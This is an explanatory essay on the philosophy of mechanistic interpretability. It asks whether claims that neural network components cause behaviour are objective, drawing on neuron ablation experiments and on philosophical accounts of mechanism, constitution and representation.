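# Are causal claims about neural network components objective or relative to the observer?

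## What is claimed when a component is said to cause a behaviour

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine learning research that tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by finding the causal processes inside it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) uses "mechanistic" as philosophers of science do, where a mechanism is a set of entities and activities whose organisation produces or maintains some phenomenon. Researchers usually report their findings as claims that a component causes, controls or implements something the network does. A component is any part of a network that an investigator singles out, such as a neuron, an attention head or a set of weights. Interpretability researchers and philosophers disagree about whether such causal claims report facts about the network or descriptions that the interpreter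 has chosen for it.

A demonstration from Goodfire, an American AI start-up, provides a concrete case for the disagreement. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay Goodfire published in October 2026, Nick Cammarata argues that individual neurons in modern networks are far easier to understand than most of the field had believed. One of his examples uses Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba language model with about 32 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) describes how the model was given a riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of the film *The Lion King*, and answered "Scar", the film's villain. When the experimenters removed a "Lion King" group of 18 neurons, the model instead answered "Simba", the hero. The probability of "Scar" was 0.24 after this removal, compared with 0.91 when the experimenters instead removed 18 random neurons from the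 same layers.

The random neurons serve as a control, because any damage to a network might upset its answers. The figure of 0.91 makes it unlikely that losing just any 18 neurons in those layers would have had the same effect. A natural summary of the result is that these 18 neurons control the answer. Knowing what the experimenters changed helps clarify what that summary implies.

### Networks and interventions

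A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. The numbers that the network computes for a particular input are its activations. They differ from the weights, which are set in training and then stay the same for every input.

A typical layer has two parts. The first contains attention heads, each of which carries information from some positions in the text to others, so that the list at the end of a riddle can take in what the earlier words said. The second is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each position separately. Neurons, as Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, define them in Goodfire's companion paper, are the hidden units of the MLP layers. If *a*ᵢ is the activation of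 neuron *i*, and *w*ᵢ is the fixed list of weights through which that neuron writes its output, then the MLP adds to the running list the sum

*a*₁*w*₁ + *a*₂*w*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*w*ₙ

Each neuron therefore contributes a fixed pattern, and its activation determines the pattern's strength and sign. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a score for every possible next token, then converts the scores into probabilities. Goodfire's 0.24 and 0.91 are next-token probabilities.

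A circuit is a subset of a network's components, together with the connections between them, that researchers credit with producing a given behaviour. Goodfire found its 18 neurons in an attribution graph, a diagram of the components that fed into one another on the way to the output for a single prompt. The neurons alone are not a circuit, because they don't include the connections.

Observing activations can show which inputs make a neuron fire, but establishing what the firing does requires an intervention. The researcher sets some part of the network to a chosen value, overriding whatever normally determines it, and lets the rest of the network compute from there. Neural networks suit this method unusually well. Unlike with a brain or an economy, a researcher can run the same weights on the same input twice, changing one value the second time, so that apart from rounding error, any difference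 in the output comes from that change.

Ablation is an intervention that removes a component's normal signal. A neuron always has some activation, so the signal has to be replaced with something, and Yavuz distinguishes several options. Zero ablation replaces it with zero, mean ablation with the neuron's average activation over a separate set of prompts, and resampling with the neuron's activation on some other prompt. According to Yavuz, Goodfire did not publish which intervention it used to remove the 18 neurons or how it chose that number.

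Activation patching goes further by copying in activations from a source the researcher chose for its content. In Yavuz's version of the Lion King case, one prompt asks who the film's main character is (Simba), and another asks who killed the main character's father (Scar). The researcher runs the model on the first prompt, stores the activations of some chosen neurons, and writes them over the same neurons' activations while the model processes the second. If the answer changes from "Scar" to "Simba", the copied activations were enough, in that setting, to change it.

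### What "these neurons control the answer" might mean

The most modest reading is that removing the neurons changes the answer. Goodfire tested this directly, and the reported figures support it for the riddle in question. But the claim is about the group as a whole. Removing only seventeen of the neurons, or ten, or four, might have had the same effect, and Yavuz points out that the published result does not settle how small the group could be. The claim is also about one riddle. Anyone who says that the neurons control the model's answers about *The Lion King* is generalising to other questions, and would need to test the same group on rephrasings and different riddles.

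"Control" can also mean that the neurons are enough to bring the answer about. Arora, Wu and colleagues used the word this way in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), when they reported that about 100 MLP neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour. To establish sufficiency, a researcher would have to do something like copy the group's activations from a run that ends in "Scar" into a run that would have ended in another name, and check whether "Scar" comes out. Removing the group and watching the answer change does not show that the group is sufficient.

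A component can be necessary for an answer without being sufficient for it, or the reverse. Suppose an experimenter disables the model's whole final layer and the answer "Scar" disappears. The final layer was necessary in that setting, but it plays a part in every answer the model gives, and nobody would say that it suffices for this one. A component can also be capable of producing an answer that remains when the component is removed, because another part of the network produces it instead. Yavuz cites earlier work that found this in real networks, where "backup" attention heads take over when researchers ablate the heads that normally do the job.

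On a stronger reading, the 18 neurons are the main cause, but the sentence doesn't specify which other causes they are being compared with. The answer "Scar" also depends on the wording of the riddle, the attention heads that carried that wording to the final position, many other neurons, and the text from which the model learned the film's plot. The gap between 0.24 and 0.91 shows that the group matters much more than an arbitrary group of the same size, but not how it ranks among the serious candidates. Ranking them would also require a way to measure each candidate's share. That may be easy if the neurons' effects simply add up, but if some neurons act only in combination, it is unclear how much of the joint effect belongs to any one of them.

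The most ambitious reading is that the neurons carry out a step that one can name. Yavuz's two-hop question suggests this reading because answering it requires identifying the main character and then working out who killed that character's father. A model that completed the first step but not the second might well answer "Simba". Goodfire's result fits this account and could be taken to show that the group performs the second step. But "Lion King" would then be an odd name for the group, since a model that could no longer identify the film should also have trouble producing "Simba". Moreover, when the three small models that Yavuz tested get two-hop questions wrong, they typically give the intermediate answer even without any intervention. Any sufficiently targeted disturbance might therefore change "Scar" to "Simba", so the change need not mean that the model lost one particular step.

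Evidence for a named step therefore has to include more than a changed answer. As Yavuz summarises their work, Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons that encode the intermediate steps in questions leading from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, and they could steer those neurons to change the output. Even a well-supported name may be an incomplete description. In Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, raises this worry about Cammarata's essay. He grants that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does, but doubts that they can guarantee a complete picture.

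### Four senses of "objective"

Calling one of these claims objective may mean at least four things, and a claim can be objective in one of these senses without being objective in the others.

A claim may be objective in that its truth does not depend on what anyone believes. The probability of "Scar" after the removal was 0.24, and it would have been 0.24 if everyone at Goodfire had expected 0.9. In an older example from Cammarata's essay, researchers had long treated one neuron in an image model as a standard case of polysemanticity, because it responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars and so seemed to do several unrelated jobs. Cammarata now thinks that it detects V-shapes. Hindustan Times reports that it also fires for pool tables but not for a snail's shell. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes Cammarata's general verdict that polysemanticity is "often more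 a claim about the observer than the neuron". Whether or not he is right about V-shapes, the neuron fired for the same images under both descriptions.

People also call a causal claim objective when it does not depend on a choice of variables or contrasts. The variables are the quantities into which an investigator divides the system. Goodfire used neurons. Many other researchers use the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to re-express the activations of the first in units that are easier to interpret. A cause that is simple to describe in terms of neurons may be spread across many features, and vice versa. A contrast is the alternative that an investigator compares with what actually happened. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on every question. Replacing it with zero may change the answer a lot, but replacing it with its average changes nothing, because the average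 is also 3. Both findings are true, so "this neuron affects the answer" is incomplete without a stated comparison.

Objectivity can also mean uniqueness, where exactly one account of the behaviour meets the standard for correctness. If two groups with no neuron in common could each turn "Scar" into "Simba", both facts would hold whatever anyone believed, but neither group would be *the* one that controls the answer. How often this happens is an empirical question. Yavuz's later tests of 12-neuron groups bear on it, as does the finding in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Williams and colleagues object to expecting uniqueness on more general grounds. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells, and find mechanisms nested inside other mechanisms, without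 having to decide which level is the real one.

Finally, an objective claim may be one that holds regardless of anybody's purposes. Williams and colleagues think that the best way to divide up a network depends on whether the researcher wants to control its outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception. Dependence on purposes is easy to confuse with dependence on variables, because people usually choose their variables with a purpose in mind. But a purpose can guide that choice without affecting the result. An engineer who wants to correct a wrong answer may study neurons because they are convenient to edit, but the size of the effect she measures does not depend on her wish to edit them. Claims about the "main cause" may be harder to separate from purposes. An engineer and a historian of the training data could agree on every measurement, yet the engineer might call a group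 of neurons the main cause while the historian might call a set of documents the main cause.

Velocity is a useful comparison because it is relative but not a matter of opinion. Suppose a passenger walks towards the front of a train at 1 metre per second while the train moves along the track at 30. Her velocity is 1 metre per second relative to the carriage and 31 relative to the ground, and she has no velocity apart from a frame of reference. Once somebody has picked the frame, anyone with a tape measure and a stopwatch can find her velocity, and a person who says she is moving at 5 metres per second relative to the carriage is wrong. Her velocity relative to the carriage would also be the same if no one had a reason to care about it. So a claim can depend on a chosen frame and still be independent of beliefs and purposes, and the question it addresses can have a unique answer within that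 frame.

The comparison with physics is limited. Physicists can convert a velocity from one frame to another, at everyday speeds just by adding or subtracting the velocity of the train, but interpretability researchers have to run separate experiments to find the effects of zeroing a group of neurons and of patching it, because no general rule converts one effect into the other.

### Three positions

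On one view, mechanisms belong to the network itself, and a correct causal claim describes an organisation that existed before anyone looked for it. A rival view holds that causal claims are observer-relative, meaning that they are true only because of how an interpreter describes or uses the system. A third view holds that they are perspective-relative. Someone must fix a question, a contrast or a set of variables before a claim can be true or false, but the network then determines which it is.

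## Causing, constituting and referring

Researchers use several verbs for what a component does, each with a different meaning. In its weakest sense, "controls" means only that changing some neurons would change the answer. "Implements" usually means that the neurons' activity is part of the process that produces the answer, and that this process matches the steps of some algorithm. Showing that match requires a separate formal test. "Represents" relates a component to something outside the network, so if 18 neurons in Qwen3-32B represent *The Lion King*, they stand in some relation to a film.

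Philosophers use "constitution" for the relation between a behaviour and the parts whose organised activity makes it up, and "reference" for the relation between an internal state and what it is about. Evidence of causation does not establish either one. If a volunteer is asked to complete a word beginning with "str", her heartbeat makes a difference to the result, because she would fail if her heart stopped. But the philosopher Carl Craver did not count the heartbeat as part of the mechanism for completing words in *Explaining the Brain* (2007), as Baumgartner and Casini (2025) note in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*. He needed a test that would include the brain activity and exclude the heartbeat.

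### Changing the part and eliciting the whole

Craver's test for constitutive relevance is mutual manipulability. In the version Kistler (2025) quotes in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, a part's activity is constitutively relevant to a whole's activity if the two are "related as part to whole", some ideal intervention on the part's activity would change the whole's, and some ideal intervention on the whole's activity would change the part's.

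Suppose a language model reads "Anna left the key in the drawer. When she came back, she opened the" and continues with "drawer". A researcher suspects that one attention head helps the model recover the word by carrying it from its earlier position to the last one. The head is part of the network, so the part-whole condition holds. To manipulate the behaviour through the head, she ablates the head and checks whether the probability of "drawer" falls. To test the other direction, she leaves the head intact and checks whether its activity differs between prompts that require the model to recover an earlier word and prompts that don't.

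Each direction guards against a different mistake. Eliciting the behaviour should keep out the heart, which beats much the same whether or not its owner is completing words. Interfering with the part keeps out by-products. Craver's example is the extra blood that flows to the brain during a mental task. It reliably accompanies the task, but preventing the increase would not stop anyone from performing it. A neuron could be a by-product in the same way, firing whenever the model recovers an earlier word while its removal leaves the answer alone. (Craver's official rule for calling a component irrelevant was stricter than this, since it required both kinds of manipulation to fail. Baumgartner and Casini point out that he excluded blood flow on the strength of one.)

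The problem is the phrase "ideal intervention", which Craver took from James Woodward's theory of causation. In that theory, an ideal intervention on one thing may affect a second thing only through the first. Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter argued in 2016 that nobody can intervene on a behaviour so that its parts are affected only through the behaviour. A behaviour cannot change unless some of its parts change, so whatever changes the behaviour also changes some of the parts directly.

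The attention head shows what they mean, because the researcher has to give the model a suitable prompt to get it to recover "drawer", and the prompt alters the head's activity on the way to the answer. She cannot intervene on the behaviour separately. If the prompt changed the behaviour and the behaviour then changed the head, a whole would be causing its own part, which both sides of the debate reject. *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021) cites David Lewis's argument that causes and effects have to be distinct, so speaking a whole sentence does not cause the speaking of its first half. If instead the prompt changes the head and the behaviour by separate routes, it is not an ideal intervention.

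The recording still has value. Kistler says the dispute is over what such experiments establish, not whether scientists run them or whether they are relevant. Woodward later relaxed his definition so that an intervention on a whole may also change the parts it depends on. Kistler reports Blanchard's objection that, under the relaxed definition, wholes count as having causal powers that belong only to their parts. In a network, an entire layer might count as doing what one of its heads does.

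### Matched experiments

Craver's own repair, made with Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich, was to describe the behaviour as a process with an input condition and an output condition, rather than as a thing on which anyone intervenes. In their example, the roundworm *C. elegans* backs away when something touches its head. The touch is the input, the retreat is the output, and a touch-sensitive neuron called ALML fires in between. An experimenter can coherently intervene on the start of this process by tapping the worm.

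Craver and colleagues then give four conditions that together suffice to show that a component belongs to the mechanism:

1. When the experimenter supplies the input but suppresses the component's activity, the output changes or fails to appear.
2. When the experimenter stimulates the component directly, the output appears.
3. When the experimenter supplies the input and the output follows, the component's activity occurs too.
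4. The activity in the suppression and stimulation experiments is of the same kind as the activity that occurs naturally, and the two fall within overlapping ranges.

For the head, suppression means ablating it on the "drawer" prompt. Stimulation could mean taking its activity from an unablated run on that prompt, patching it into a run where Anna left the key in the cupboard, and checking whether the model now outputs "drawer". The natural activity is the head's activity in a run with no interference.

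The matching condition is needed because a word like "activated" can cover different events. A light touch might make a worm's neuron fire in oscillating bursts, while an experimenter makes it fire in a continuous train at 80 hertz. If the worm turns in both cases, the experimenter still hasn't shown that the bursts would make it turn. Craver and colleagues also mention that overstimulating the ALML neuron can kill it, though brushing the worm with a hair could not. An interpretability researcher who multiplies a head's output by twenty runs a similar risk. Activation patching is safer in this respect because it copies values that the head actually takes on some input.

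Craver and colleagues treat meeting these conditions as evidence that a component belongs to a mechanism. In their view, it belongs because its activity lies causally between the input and the output, as a stage in a continuous process that leads from one to the other. A component could therefore belong to a mechanism and still fail the intervention tests. In their first example, a person with two kidneys can lose one without any change in the concentration of her blood plasma, because the other compensates. Backup attention heads compensate in the same way when they take over after an ablation. Their second example is the bottom bracket of a bicycle, the fixed housing in which the spindle between the pedals turns. The bicycle won't go without it, but pedalling doesn't change it, and stimulating it wouldn't propel the bicycle.

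The bracket matters for networks because their fixed weights behave like brackets. They help to explain how the model recovers "drawer", but recording the weights while the model runs reveals nothing. Only the head's activity on a particular input can meet all four conditions.

Baumgartner and Casini think that the repair abandons Craver's original aim. A chain from touch to neuron to retreat is ordinary causation, so constitution no longer looks like a separate relation. And because the conditions are merely sufficient, a component that fails them may still be relevant, whereas Craver wanted to judge explanations by whether they included all and only the relevant parts. This second objection also applies to circuits, because presenting a circuit means claiming that its components produce the behaviour and that the rest do not. Matched experiments can support only the first claim.

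Baumgartner and Casini also find "causally between" ambiguous. It might mean that a causal path runs from the input through the component to the output. The conditions are then stronger than necessary, because natural activity together with either suppression or stimulation would already establish such a path. Or it might mean that, in some single setting, the input's effect actually travels through the component. The conditions are then too weak, which they prove by constructing a small causal system.

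Their system translates easily into a network. Suppose a cue in the prompt can make a model produce a certain word. The cue always activates neuron N, while its effect on head H depends on the type of text:

| Type of text | What the cue does to H | What produces the word |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | Nothing; H is always active | H and N together |
| Recipes | Nothing; H is always inactive | H alone |
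| Computer code | Activates it | N alone |

Ablating H in letters removes the word, and activating H in recipes produces it. Recording H in code shows that it is active whenever the cue leads to the word. Every condition holds, and the values of H match. Yet the cue never produces the word through H, because the cue affects H only in code, where H has no effect on the word.

Baumgartner and Casini describe a stricter test that detects the error. The researcher uses one type of text, changes the cue while holding N at the value it would have had without the change, and checks whether the word still changes. The example is also a practical reason to be wary of a circuit whose ablation, patching and recording results come from different sets of prompts.

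A broader reading of "between" would include fixed supports such as the bracket. Baumgartner and Casini object that it would also include gravity and oxygen unless only parts of the bicycle are eligible, and the new account leaves out the bicycle as a whole. This objection seems less serious for a single neural network, because anyone can say which weights belong to the model, and using that boundary to list candidates does not require intervening on the whole model.

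Their own theory, "No De-Coupling", turns the original objection into a definition. On this theory, a component constitutes a behaviour if it belongs to a minimal set of the behaviour's parts such that everything that changes the behaviour also changes at least one member of the set, however many further causes researchers take into account. Both kidneys qualify, though perhaps in different minimal sets, and the bracket does not. Researchers can support such a claim only inductively, by trying and failing to change the behaviour without changing any member of the set. Ruling a component out takes a similarly long search, since it might belong to another set that nobody has tried.

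### What lies between a prompt and an answer

If constitution is causal betweenness, in the sense of lying on a causal path from the prompt to the answer, it excludes very little in a language model. Later layers receive whatever earlier ones add, so almost every head lies on such a path. There are a few exceptions. In the last layer, a head's output at any position other than the final one cannot affect the next token, because no later layer can move it to the final position. A neuron also contributes nothing to a run in which its activation is exactly zero.

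Experiments will not narrow down the set of components between input and output much further unless someone decides how large an effect must be to count. Most ablations will change an output probability at least slightly. The 18 random neurons that Goodfire removed as a control were almost certainly between the riddle and the answer, just as the "Lion King" neurons were. Being between the riddle and the answer is not a matter of degree, so it can't distinguish the two groups, which differed in how much removing them changed the probability of "Scar".

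Specifying the behaviour as a contrast helps more. If the question is why the model says "drawer" after one prompt and "cupboard" after another, only activity that differs between the two runs can account for the different outputs. A head that tracks punctuation will do nearly the same thing in both runs, so it can be left out of the explanation, although it might be essential to explaining a misplaced comma. But changing one word slightly alters many activations downstream, so the researcher still needs a threshold for how large a difference counts.

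Kistler worries instead that betweenness puts everything in a single line, while mechanisms also have levels. A head and the layer that contains it both lie between the prompt and the answer, but we can't infer from this alone that one is inside the other. He proposes that researchers build a purely causal model for each candidate part, then combine the models using what they know about the variables and about where and when the activities occur. Researchers can get some of this knowledge from the architecture, such as which layer a head is in, but not whether 18 neurons scattered over several layers form a unit.

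### When a state is about something

A component can be part of a behaviour without being about anything, so claiming that it represents something requires further evidence. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) summarises three conditions that the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed in 2023. For an internal state to represent a property in the context of a task, the state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform the task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property.

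Their example comes from a puzzle that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and has to say whether the two pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network for the task in which two hidden neurons deal with the faces. Let *x*₃ and *x*₄ be 1 for a smile and 0 for a frown. The activations of the two neurons are

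*h*₃ = max(0, *x*₃ − *x*₄)

*h*₄ = max(0, *x*₄ − *x*₃)

If the faces match, both activations are 0. If only the first face smiles, *h*₃ is 1, and if only the second smiles, *h*₄ is 1. So the two activations are equal exactly when the expressions are the same, which is the information condition. Neither neuron carries all of this information alone, since *h*₃ is 0 both when the faces match and when only the second one smiles. The rest of the network uses the information by combining this pair with a corresponding pair for the shapes to reach its answer.

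We can make the state misrepresent the faces. If we give the network two identical shapes and two smiling faces, the right answer is yes. But if we also set *h*₃ to 1, the hidden neurons enter the state that normally goes with a smile and a frown, and the network answers no. This internal misrepresentation of the faces explains the wrong answer.

Information is easy to find in a network's activations. Researchers often train a small classifier, or probe, to read some property off them, and it may succeed with information that the network never uses, much as a brain scanner can detect a mental task from blood flow. Ablation or patching can show whether the information has any effect on performance. Misrepresentation is harder to test because it presupposes a standard of correctness. The neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts makes a mistake whenever it fires at a car if it represents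 cats, but is right in both cases if it represents V-shapes, as Cammarata believes. Harding's condition requires that some firings could be errors, but does not determine which ones are.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues for dropping the condition that a representation must be able to misrepresent. Harding defends the condition on the grounds that representation should explain why a system succeeds and misrepresentation why it fails. The paper replies that neither explains anything by itself. That may be right about explanation, but without some notion of error it is hard to say what the two accounts of the cat neuron disagree about, since they agree on every image that makes it fire.

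The faces example also depends on Geiger and colleagues' explicit assumption that the inputs and outputs already have meanings. The hidden neurons represent "same expression" because *x*₃ and *x*₄ stand for expressions. If the same two numbers stood for the positions of light switches, the neurons would represent "same position", but every activation and ablation result would be the same.

### Hands and blueberries

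These relations are harder to separate in living minds. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about AI alignment as tsvibt, frames control in a mind as a question of what determines its effects on the world. One candidate is a "rudder", an element that a person could adjust to steer the whole mind. In *Telopheme, telophore, and telotect* (2023), he asks what else must be in place for an element to steer anything. A utility function, which scores possible worlds by how good they are, does nothing without a model of the world and a way of choosing actions. He looks for a minimal set of elements that lets the goal take effect, because counting the entire rest of the mind as support would explain nothing. Much the same difficulty arises in deciding which heads count when nearly all of them lie between the prompt and the answer.

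A reader suggested in the comments that this support does for values something like what grounding does for symbols. Benson-Tilsen agreed and posted a passage about blueberries from his work in progress, a revised version of which appears on his blog in *Ah Motiva 2* (2025). In it, he reaches for some blueberries, which in some way expresses his values, and asks where the values are. The circuits that control his hands work as they do because of the size and shape of his hands. His visual system has learned to bring blueberries to his attention. One might say that these circuits and this learned attention are only downstream of the real value, which lies deeper and directs them.

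Benson-Tilsen doubts that this excludes them. To like blueberries he has to know what they are, which requires interacting with them. Valuing blueberries therefore depends on being able to refer to them, and in the revised version he adds that this ability depends on being able to investigate the world by hand. He grants that different hands would have served about as well. But something has to play that role, and he argues that whatever does helps constitute the fact that he values blueberries.

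The argument moves between relations that the earlier tests keep separate. On a particular occasion, the hand circuits lie between seeing the berries and grasping them, so they are part of the mechanism for reaching. They may also represent something about the berries, since a grip that forms too wide misrepresents their size and the grasp fails for that reason. But neither role makes them part of the valuing. To show that they are part of it, Benson-Tilsen claims that reference runs through the hands, and his main evidence is about how a person learns what blueberries are. Someone who learned about blueberries by picking them and later lost the use of her hands could presumably still like them. Her hands then look like a past cause of the reference rather than a present part of it.

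Benson-Tilsen could reply that her eyes, her memory and her ability to ask for blueberries now play the role. That is plausible, but it weakens the claim, which no longer implies that any particular circuit is part of the value. His example of friendship better supports the idea that values are spread out. A friendship partly consists of habits of attention, such as noticing the friend in the street, and these can revive it after a period of neglect. He asks how the friendship could survive if someone deleted everything in the mind that merely modelled the friend. This imagined ablation concerns what sustains the friendship now, regardless of how it began. He leaves open whether a more cleanly designed mind could store its values in one place.

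### What the interpreter has to supply

Much of the disagreement about the hands arises because the behaviour hasn't been specified. The circuits that guide the hand are part of the mechanism for reaching for a berry, but probably not of the mechanism for choosing blueberries over raspberries, since that choice could be made by speech. Craver and colleagues hold that every mechanism is a mechanism for some behaviour. There is "no mechanism of the worm", they write, only mechanisms for the things that the worm does, and even a stopped clock has working parts only because people first think of it as running. In the same way, a language model has no mechanism apart from some behaviour. The head that carries "drawer" forward belongs to the mechanism for recovering earlier words, but it may play no part in making verbs agree with their subjects. If the behaviour is predicting text in general,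 almost every component belongs to the mechanism.

An interpreter has fewer decisions to make if she claims only that a component controls an outcome. She has to specify the intervention and the outcome, but not where a behaviour begins and ends or what counts as part of it.

The interpreter has to supply more for claims about reference. Harding's conditions apply relative to a task, so a state that represents "same expression" in the puzzle might represent something else, or nothing, when the network performs another task. *Representation in large language models* accepts this relativity for practical research but holds that a general account of representation should avoid it. Geiger and colleagues also stipulate what the inputs mean in their example, but the interpreter may not be free to do this for the "Lion King" neurons. Those neurons are presumably connected with the film through the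 text from which the model learned about it, and that connection is a fact about the model's history that no intervention on the neurons could reveal.

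## The view that mechanisms belong to the network itself

A realist about mechanisms can accept that a researcher has to specify which behaviour she is studying. Choosing to study how a model recovers the word "drawer" does not create the attention head that recovers it, just as asking how blood circulates did not create the heart. On this view, the network's parts were affecting one another in definite ways before anyone studied them, and a causal claim is correct if it describes those effects.

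### Interventions without an experimenter

Philosophical support for this view comes largely from Woodward's theory of causation, on which one thing causes another if some ideal intervention on the first would change the second. The theory doesn't make causation depend on experimenters, though the word "intervention" may suggest that it does. Some other theories do tie causation to human agency. Peter Menzies and Huw Price, for example, proposed in 1993 that one event causes another if and only if bringing about the first would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about the second.

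The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes two difficulties for Menzies and Price's proposal. Friction between continental plates caused the 1989 San Francisco earthquake, but nobody can move continental plates. Menzies and Price reply that seismologists can manipulate models that resemble the plates. But a model is a guide to the earthquake only if the same causal processes operate in both, so the reply relies on the notion of causation, which the proposal was meant to explain.

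The other difficulty is that a free action can still be a bad experiment. Low atmospheric pressure causes both a low barometer reading and a storm. If an experimenter looks up the pressure and freely sets the barometer's dial to match, its reading will still correlate with storms without causing them. Similarly, if she freely gives patients a drug that does nothing, they may recover because they expect to.

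Neither experimenter has carried out an ideal intervention, because each change is linked to the outcome by a route that bypasses the supposed cause. Woodward's definition of an intervention consists of causal requirements and doesn't mention people. Human actions can meet these requirements, but so could a software fault. However, the definition itself uses causation, so it cannot reduce causal claims to non-causal ones. This is probably not a problem for a realist, who wants to know whether causal claims are true and need not translate them into non-causal terms.

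Ideal interventions are easy to carry out in a network, where a researcher can overwrite one component and leave the rest alone. If *H* is the output of the head that recovers "drawer" and *h* is the value she writes in, the result is

P("drawer" | prompt, do(*H* = *h*))

where "do" marks a value that someone or something has imposed. For given weights and a given prompt, this probability follows by arithmetic, and it has the same value whether or not anybody ever runs the experiment.

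### Explanations inside the network

There is one such fact for every component, prompt and replacement value, but a mechanism is supposed to be an organisation, not an enormous list of experimental results. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks contain more than such a list. Under their Explanatory View Hypothesis, a trained network contains implicit explanations of its own behaviour, which researchers can extract and understand. They call the idealised explanation of a model's behaviour, based on the internal structures it has learned, an *ur-explanation*.

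On this view, an explanation can be right or wrong about a network's mechanism. Suppose one program multiplies 6 by 7 by adding seven sixes, while another adds the logarithms of the two numbers and converts the sum back. An explanation that describes repeated addition predicts the output of both programs, so it is what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call behaviourally faithful to both. It is explanatorily faithful only to the first, because only the first performs those steps. In their formal definition, an explanation *E* is explanatorily faithful to a model over a range of inputs to the extent that, at each layer *i*, the activations *s*ᵢ given by *E* closely match the model's actual activations *x*ᵢ.

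They also set four conditions on a mechanistic explanation, including that it be "model-level", falsifiable and "causal-mechanistic". A model-level explanation concerns the network itself, not a larger product built around it, such as a chatbot that can search the web. A causal-mechanistic explanation traces how each step leads to the next without gaps. Saying that a heated metal rod expands because its atoms vibrate harder and move further apart describes a mechanism, whereas saying that it expands because all metals do only cites a law.

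Finally, it must be "ontic", a term from the philosophy of science for explanations that consist of real things. "Epistemic" explanations, by contrast, aim to make something understandable or predictable and may use idealisations that correspond to nothing real. Ayonrinde and Jaburi imagine someone saying that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed the pen. This explanation traces a causal chain, but it is not ontic because there is no aether.

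An explanation can be ontic in two senses, though. In the first, it mentions only real things, which the explanation about the pen fails to do. In the second, the explanation is itself part of the world and exists before anyone states it. The ur-explanation has to be ontic in the second sense, which is much harder to establish.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi try to establish this view by adapting the philosopher Hilary Putnam's "no miracles" argument for scientific realism. Putnam held that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't approximately true. Similarly, networks make accurate predictions about data they were not trained on, which would be a miracle if their internal representations bore no relation to the structure of the world. The same argument then applies to an interpreter's explanation of the network. If her explanation predicts the activations at every layer,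 and those activations behave as representations when she intervenes on them, it would be a miracle if her explanation did not roughly match the ur-explanation.

The first step is too weak because success on new inputs doesn't show which procedure a system uses, or whether that procedure is tidy enough to count as an explanation. Both multiplication programs give the right answers for numbers nobody has tried before. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that some models may rely on memorised answers or "bags of faulty heuristics".

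The second step is stronger because it looks inside the network, but it assumes there is an ur-explanation to match. A sceptic could accept every measurement and still say that the interpreter has only produced an accurate summary of the activations. The formal definition doesn't rule this out, since it compares *E* with activations, which exist whether or not they form an explanation.

A network always has at least one explanation, which is a complete record of its calculations on a given input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the "straightforward explanation" and say it is usually a poor one because it is neither concise nor illuminating. But it is perfectly faithful by their formal definition. The ur-explanation's advantage over the record must therefore be that it compresses the calculations into concepts the network has learned. However, Ayonrinde and Jaburi also say that the best explanation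 depends on the interpreter's concepts and aims, and that somebody has to choose a level of precision and a way to measure it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's argument shows that every network contains a computation that an account can describe correctly or incorrectly. They assume that this computation has exactly one compact explanation, and they explicitly leave it to future work to show that humans could understand that explanation. The assumption may still be true of particular networks. They cite a published account of how a small network does modular arithmetic as one that seems to match its model layer by layer, but they say that some other accounts noticeably change a model's performance when researchers substitute them for part of its computation.

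Even a circuit that matches well may be wrong. Suppose one in every hundred proposed circuits is right, and a test passes all the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. Of a hundred proposals, the test will pass one right circuit and about five wrong ones, so a circuit that passes has only about a one in six chance of being right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that the tests researchers run in practice may be much too weak to establish explanatory faithfulness.

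### Borrowing from biology

If mechanistic explanations have to be justified separately for each network, realists need a way to find out which networks support them. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose that once an AI system is complex enough, researchers should study it as biologists study organisms. They are responding to work in explainable AI that develops separate methods for separate purposes. One such method, LIME, approximates a classifier with a simpler model to show which features of an input mattered to a decision. Kästner and Crook argue that no collection of such results will explain how the whole system works or predict what it will do in unfamiliar conditions.

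Biologists instead break an activity down into smaller functions (decomposition), assign each function to a part of the organism (localisation), and interfere with the parts to see what happens. For the "drawer" prompt, a researcher might guess that the model first detects that an earlier word is needed, then finds the word, then copies it forward. She assigns the copying to one head and ablates it. If the model copies the word as well as before, another component may have taken over, she may have chosen the wrong head, or "copying" may never have been a separate step.

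Experimental testing gives a better reason for realism than the argument from miracles does. The researcher invents the decomposition, but she doesn't control whether experiments support it. If she keeps revising it until it holds up under interventions that could have refuted it, she has some reason to think it describes an organisation she didn't impose on the network.

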